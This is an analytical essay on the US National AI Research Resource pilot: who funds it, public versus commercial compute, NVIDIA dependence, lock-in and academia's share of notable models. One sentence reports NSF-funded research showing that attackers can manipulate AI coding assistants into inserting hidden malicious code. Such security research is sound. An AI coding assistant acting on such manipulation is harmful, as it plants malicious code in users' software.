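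The Public AI Network (2024) has the most ambitious plan. It wants AI systems that everyone can use free or at cost, that the public ultimately controls, and that stay public permanently. It argues that regulation can slow AI development but not direct it, so the public must also build its own systems. It expects a reliable public service to force private companies to compete on price and quality. The security technologist Bruce Schneier also wants publicly developed models to set a competitive baseline for commercial ones. On this view, public money can create a rival to the companies' platforms, whereas the critics expect it to expand those platforms.

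AI Now has replied that public projects such as Empire AI are too small to change the market. This is a serious objection to a public option meant to put competitive pressure on Amazon or Microsoft, but it has little force against a university cluster meant to equip researchers.

### Whether more AI research is desirable

The Public AI Network is furthest from the pause that AI Now and Data & Society wanted, because it wants public systems to earn people's trust and so speed up AI adoption. Sitaraman and Parek also want more capacity, mainly for useful work that companies neglect because it isn't profitable. In their brief, Vipra and IT for Change call for more capacity for public welfare and for poorer countries.

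Davies and Vipra come closest to AI Now's position. They question the assumption that advanced AI models will lead to scientific breakthroughs. They also point out that some of those models learn from simulations that run on hardware other than AI chips, so a government that bought only AI chips could leave AI research short of data. They want governments to review how public computing adds to the demand for data centres. Still, they think the question is increasingly how to provide public compute rather than whether to provide it.

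### Who would run it

Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, criticises an earlier Vanderbilt paper that called for the government to build its own AI systems at every level, from infrastructure to applications. His main objection is that the "more affordable mission-driven staff" the paper hoped for do not exist in AI. He argues that specialists will keep leaving for industry until the government offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers.

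He adds that the paper overlooks how the United States already provides scientific computing. NSF and the Department of Energy pay outside organisations to run national facilities, and these organisations buy machines from companies such as IBM and HPE. For example, the contractor UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Much of the software for AI is also open source, so the government can use it and help develop it without building its own version.

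Lockwood's objection weakens the case for a self-sufficient government AI industry more than the case for public ownership of research computers. The supercomputing centres at San Diego and Texas have run such machines for decades with their own staff. To expand, they would have to compete with AI companies to hire more engineers, and a grant that covers only hardware would not pay those engineers' salaries.

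## What the record shows about money, ownership and dependence

### Who pays whom

Published figures show that companies have pledged more to the pilot than NSF has committed to the programme that buys their cloud services for researchers. NVIDIA pledged $30 million, including $24 million of computing on its DGX Cloud, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits, according to NSF's list of contributions, which Granted AI's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* reproduces. Five smaller pledges with a stated value bring the total to about $57 million, of which NVIDIA and Microsoft account for almost nine-tenths. The total omits gifts without a stated value, such as the one million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips that NSF announced from Voltage Park, a smaller cloud company.

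These are pledges, and the donors set the prices. A dollar of credit costs Microsoft less than a dollar to supply, especially on machines that would otherwise stand idle. NSF doesn't appear to have published how much of the $57 million researchers have used. The closest figure is in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025), a talk by the official who ran that office. She reported that 80 per cent of partners' resources were in use by April 2025, which could mean that each was heavily used or that each had only a few projects.

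One offer on NSF's list supports the critics' suspicion that donors hope for later sales. The computer maker HPE offered to donate time on its supercomputers and to provide "discounts on supercomputing resources for potential expansion of the NAIRR pilot".

Public money flows to the cloud companies mainly through CloudBank, the NSF project that Kak and West criticised. The first CloudBank award, in 2019, was for $5 million over five years. NSF expected CloudBank to cost up to $850,000 a year to operate, so most of the award would have gone on staff and the portal. NSF paid for the computing separately, when researchers who already held its grants asked for cloud funds. By May 2024 CloudBank had served 350 awards, 227 of them related to AI, according to Fatland, Chowdhary and colleagues (2024), who helped to run it. There seems to be no published total for the computing bills, which is the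 largest gap in the record of payments.

The second phase is better documented. *UC San Diego Leads $20M Grant to Provide Commercial Cloud Resources* (Dillon, 2025) describes a $20 million grant to support about 500 projects a year on commercial clouds for five years. The San Diego team pays the cloud companies' monthly bills. By June 2026 NSF had raised its commitment to $37 million, according to HigherGov's *CloudBank 2*. That averages $7.4 million a year, or roughly $15,000 per project. The companies will receive less because the grant also pays for a help desk, training and teaching materials.

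| Direction | Amount | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA to the pilot | $30 million | Two years from 2024 | Cloud computing, software and training, at NVIDIA's valuation |
| Microsoft to the pilot | $20 million | From 2024 | Azure credits |
| Five other partners to the pilot | About $7 million | From 2024 | Pledges with a stated value, some of them "up to" |
| NSF to the first CloudBank | $5 million | Five years from 2019 | Mostly operation; excludes most cloud bills |
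| NSF to CloudBank 2 | $37 million | August 2025 to July 2030 | Cloud bills, staff and training |

CloudBank 2 also brings paid cloud computing into NAIRR. NSF says researchers can apply for it through the pilot, and that it will serve as the interface for companies' donations. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) shows that by September 2025 the pilot listed the donated services of Amazon, Google and NVIDIA's DGX Cloud as on pause. That December, researchers were due to gain free access to the paid versions of Amazon's and Google's clouds through CloudBank 2. Critics had predicted that a paid offer would follow a free one, but nothing published indicates that one caused the other, and NSF had planned the grant months earlier.

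Much larger sums go into publicly owned machines. Antypas puts total funding for NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility, led by the Texas Advanced Computing Center, at about $457 million, more than 12 times the CloudBank 2 commitment. Part of that money buys equipment from companies, and the facility's first system, Vista, runs on NVIDIA chips. If public research computing now subsidises a technology company, NVIDIA is a better candidate than Amazon or Google, and the subsidy comes through ordinary sales.

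### A full-size NAIRR against the companies' spending

The pilot's sums are small partly because Congress never funded the task force's plan, which would have cost $2.65 billion over six years, or about $440 million a year. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, together reported roughly $300 billion of capital investment in 2025. That total is approximate because the companies treat leased equipment differently and Microsoft's financial year ends in June. The annual cost of a full-size NAIRR would be about 0.15 per cent of it.

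Even that overstates what they could earn, since universities would compete for the money. A cash subsidy of this size couldn't noticeably change the companies' ability to build data centres.

The ratio doesn't measure future demand or political legitimacy, the other two benefits that critics call a subsidy. CloudBank could plausibly create future demand, since NSF promises that it will give students practice with "the same cloud technologies used by leading global companies".

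### Who owns and runs the machines

The 2021 comment said that no provider meaningfully independent of the large technology companies could supply a national resource in the short or medium term. The pilot opened just over two years later, largely on public machines. Of its first 35 projects, 27 used NSF-funded systems and eight used Department of Energy systems, according to NCSA, the Illinois centre that runs the Delta supercomputer.

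Company resources became more important as the pilot grew. By the end of March 2025, Antypas counted 266 projects on agency-supported resources and 172 on industry-supported ones, with some projects in both groups. According to her slides, the largest computing awards involved industry and the Department of Energy, so the project count probably understates the companies' share of the computing.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the public machines available as of April 2024 matched about 5,000 H100s at full use. Meta and Microsoft had each reportedly bought more than 150,000 by then. The computing time set aside for NAIRR projects would have been enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4. Nearly 88 per cent of the capacity belonged to a single machine, Summit at Oak Ridge, which was due to close that October. The other machines together matched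 roughly 600 H100s. Newer university systems, with about 1,360 H100-class chips listed by the pilot in January 2026, have since filled part of the gap.

Some public machines abroad are larger than the pilot's, which makes them a harder test of the 2021 claim. In 2022 an international group of researchers trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on the French government's Jean Zay supercomputer. BLOOM was slightly larger than GPT-3, and its training finished less than a year after the critics' comment. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) counts France among the countries whose public computing is meant to address market concentration. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which has 5,448 NVIDIA superchips, about four times the number of comparable chips on the pilot's public machines.

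Governments have their own weaknesses as suppliers. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites Britain's cancelled plan for a still larger supercomputer, estimated at £900 million, as a sign that long-term funding is hard to secure. (The government revived the project in 2025.) The institute also warns of "value capture", in which companies get most of the benefit of public machines by using them directly or by commercialising the research done on them. The NAIRR pilot requires open results, so everyone can read the research, but a large company may still be best placed to exploit it.

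Nearly all of these machines depend on NVIDIA. Every GPU that Dahan counts on the pilot's public systems is made by NVIDIA, including the 360 in Indiana's public cloud. The main alternative is San Diego's Voyager, with 336 Intel accelerators, and the pilot also offers small test systems from Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq. Jean Zay also relies on NVIDIA GPUs. Britain's resource is a partial exception, since its Cambridge machine, Dawn, uses about a thousand Intel GPUs. The critics were wrong that public bodies couldn't own and run the computers, but the dependence they described persists in the supply of chips.

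### Renting and owning

Stanford HAI's 2021 blueprint compared the estimated total cost of the Summit supercomputer over five years with the price of renting comparable GPU machines from Amazon. Renting cost about 7.5 times as much if researchers kept the machines constantly busy, and 2.8 times as much if their demand fluctuated strongly. The gap was smaller with fluctuating demand because researchers can stop renting machines they don't need, while an owner has to pay for a computer even when it is idle.

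Whether it is better to own computers or rent them depends on how busy they are. CSET reported that many of the pilot's public systems were already close to capacity with other research, which favours owning. Summit is an unusually favourable example of owning, though, because the government bought it in bulk for a laboratory that already had expert staff and enough electricity. A small college could not get the same terms.

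Renting can also cost less than the list price. Fatland and colleagues were testing software that picks the cheapest cloud, including spare capacity that a provider sells at a steep discount but may withdraw mid-job. Using that capacity for work that can stop and restart would narrow the cost gap considerably. Dillon lists other advantages of renting that a cost ratio leaves out, such as having no equipment to buy and the ability to use a very large number of machines for a short time.

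Nobody appears to have repeated Stanford's calculation for NAIRR with current chips and prices, but universities' experience suggests that the cloud is not cheap. Cloud Forum (2026), a meeting of university technology staff, surveyed 49 institutions, which ranked cost as the biggest obstacle to using the cloud and cost reduction as the weakest of ten reasons for adopting it.

### Whether users become dependent

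Evidence of lock-in would come from what researchers do when an allocation ends, such as whether they pay the same company, move to another supplier or drop the work. There seem to be no published data on this for NAIRR, even though every project has to file a final report. NSF could add a question about it to that report. There is also no public breakdown of requests by provider, beyond the split between agency and industry resources.

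A sample application that Michael and Middelkoop present as excellent shows how dependence might arise. A team runs a public website with about a million users a month and wants to answer their queries with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It expects to need 50 million input tokens (fragments of text) and 75 million output tokens each month. At OpenAI's prices this costs a little under $1,400 a month, so the team asks for $16,000 to cover a year. After that, it must find the money, apply again or rebuild the service around another model. Many teams could pay this modest sum or switch models, but stopping would be harder than after a single experiment because the website's users will have come to expect the service.

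In another of their model applications, however, the team plans to split its training runs between Intel accelerators in San Diego, for 25,000 hours, and NVIDIA GPUs at Purdue, for 50,000. So at least some researchers can already work across rival chips, although they have no reason to try on most of the pilot's machines.

NVIDIA's donation includes cloud time, software licences for the national supercomputing centres, and workshops and hackathons for the pilot's users. Even researchers who never use a commercial cloud may therefore learn to work with NVIDIA's tools.

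Universities as a whole tend to concentrate their cloud spending. In the Cloud Forum survey, 52 per cent of respondents spent more than 70 per cent of their cloud budget with one provider, down from 66 per cent a year earlier. Amazon was that provider for 18 of the 26. The decline is weak evidence of falling dependence, because the survey had only 50 responses and swings in other answers suggest that the sample changed. For example, the share of institutions using all three large clouds fell from 90 per cent in 2024 to 58 per cent in 2025, then rose to 74 per cent. The survey also covers administrative computing, and an institution may prefer one supplier for reasons other than the cost of leaving.

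The rules on interoperability are still weak. The House committee's amendment would make interoperability a legal requirement, but for now it is an aim of one of the pilot's four focus areas. CloudBank 2 is supposed to make it easier to transfer data between commercial clouds and NSF's other systems. Fatland and colleagues, who run CloudBank, have asked the cloud companies to ease "egress", which is moving data out of a provider's system and commonly incurs a fee.

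Without NAIRR, researchers would often depend on companies more directly. *After the Award* (2026), a study of academic access to frontier AI, examined ten access programmes. OpenAI or Anthropic ran six of them, and two others were university schemes that distribute credits from Anthropic or Google. The ten are only a selection, but they suggest that a researcher turned away by NAIRR would probably apply to the same companies, without the option of a public machine.

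### Research topics

Donors to the pilot influence what researchers study with the donated resources. Anthropic offered its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change. Microsoft sought up to three "grand challenge" projects and offered each as much as $3.5 million in credits, to be spent by 15 June 2026, according to UCF's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025). The topics included drug discovery, and participants would also get Microsoft's research software.

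OpenAI set aside up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and social impact. This is evidence against the fear that donors would steer academics away from scrutinising AI, though Microsoft's science projects could receive ten times as much.

The pilot has supported research that exposes weaknesses in commercial AI. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that showed how attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. Cornell researchers built a simulated environment of ropes and knots and found that AI systems handled simple untying well but did worse as the knots became more complex. Other projects identify crop pests or plan radiotherapy for cervical cancer. NSF chose these examples to advertise the programme, so they show only that it can support such research.

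A better test would compare the topics studied by researchers using company resources with those studied by researchers using public machines. The pilot publishes each project's title, abstract and allocated resources, so anyone could make this comparison, but apparently nobody has. A difference might mean only that researchers with certain questions prefer certain tools.

### Concentration and the academic gap

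Industry's lead in building AI models has not shrunk since the pilot began. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski 2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the companies' share above 90 per cent for 2025.

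It would be unfair to call this a failure of NAIRR, because the pilot never had enough capacity to compete and the computing used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months. The figures also don't support the charge that NAIRR strengthens the companies, whose share of notable models was already very high. A count of notable models leaves out most of what academics do with compute, such as testing existing models or applying them to medicine.

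In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that access to more computing was linked to more national funding and more citations, but not strongly to whether researchers worked in academia or industry. One reason may be that their evidence comes from published research, which leaves out projects that academics abandoned for lack of GPUs.

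Access is unequal among universities as well. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities accounted for about 71 per cent of users and roughly three-quarters of computing time on NSF's national computing resources. Most of those years came before the pilot, which now reaches all 50 states. But a state counts as reached even if its only project is at its largest university, and NSF's headline figures don't include how many of the pilot's users come from smaller institutions.
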